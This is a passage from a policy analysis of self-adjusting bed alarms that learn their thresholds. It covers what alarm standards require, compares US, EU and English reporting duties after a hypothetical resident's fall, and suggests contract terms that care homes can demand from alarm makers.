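For equipment within its scope, the standard requires the device to show when somebody has paused or switched off an alarm, and to let staff end that state. Ordinary users must not be able to overwrite the hospital's default settings. Staff must also be able to see adjustable alarm limits, which arguably include a learned threshold. But a nurse who saw a threshold of "2.65" on a screen could not tell from it how many exits the system now missed.

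Makers of alarm systems that use more complex processing must explain in the instructions how the software changes an alarm's priority or delay. But the standard makes logs optional, so a maker could comply without keeping a record of these automatic changes.

### One care home under each set of rules

A care home's self-adjusting bed alarm might drift as far as the one in the invented ward and miss most attempts to leave bed. One night a resident could get up without an alert, fall and break a hip.

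| Where the home is | Who had a duty that could have revealed the drift | Who must be told about the injury | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nursing home | The maker, through its quality system | The maker, if the home suspects the alarm; the maker then tells the FDA | The home has no specific duty to measure missed exits |
| EU, high-risk medical device, once the rules apply | The maker and the home, by monitoring the system | The maker and the authorities, if the device may be at fault | Models already on sale may be exempt |
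| EU, class I device | The maker, under device law | The authorities, by the maker, if it learns that the device may be at fault | Article 15(4) probably does not apply |
| England, medical device | The maker, by monitoring the device after sale | The CQC, by the home; the MHRA, by the maker, if the device may be at fault | The maker may never learn of the fall |
| England, ordinary care technology | The home, under its general duty to provide safe care | The CQC, by the home | No device rule makes the maker look for drift |

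In England, the home would also have to be open with the resident or their representative about a serious safety incident. But if nobody at the home knew that the threshold had changed, the home could honestly report that the alarm had not sounded and still omit the reason.

Before the fall, only the EU's high-risk rules would clearly have required the home to warn anyone outside it, and only if staff had reason to suspect a problem. An American assisted living facility could have even fewer duties than a nursing home, because the federal reporting rules for care providers do not cover all residential care.

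A home can fill much of the gap through its purchase contract. It could require the maker to disclose whether dismissals affect future alerts, keep a record of every threshold change for several years, and get the home's approval before a change takes effect. A large hospital group could probably insist on those terms, but a single care home has less bargaining power and would do better to buy jointly with other homes or choose an alarm with a fixed threshold.
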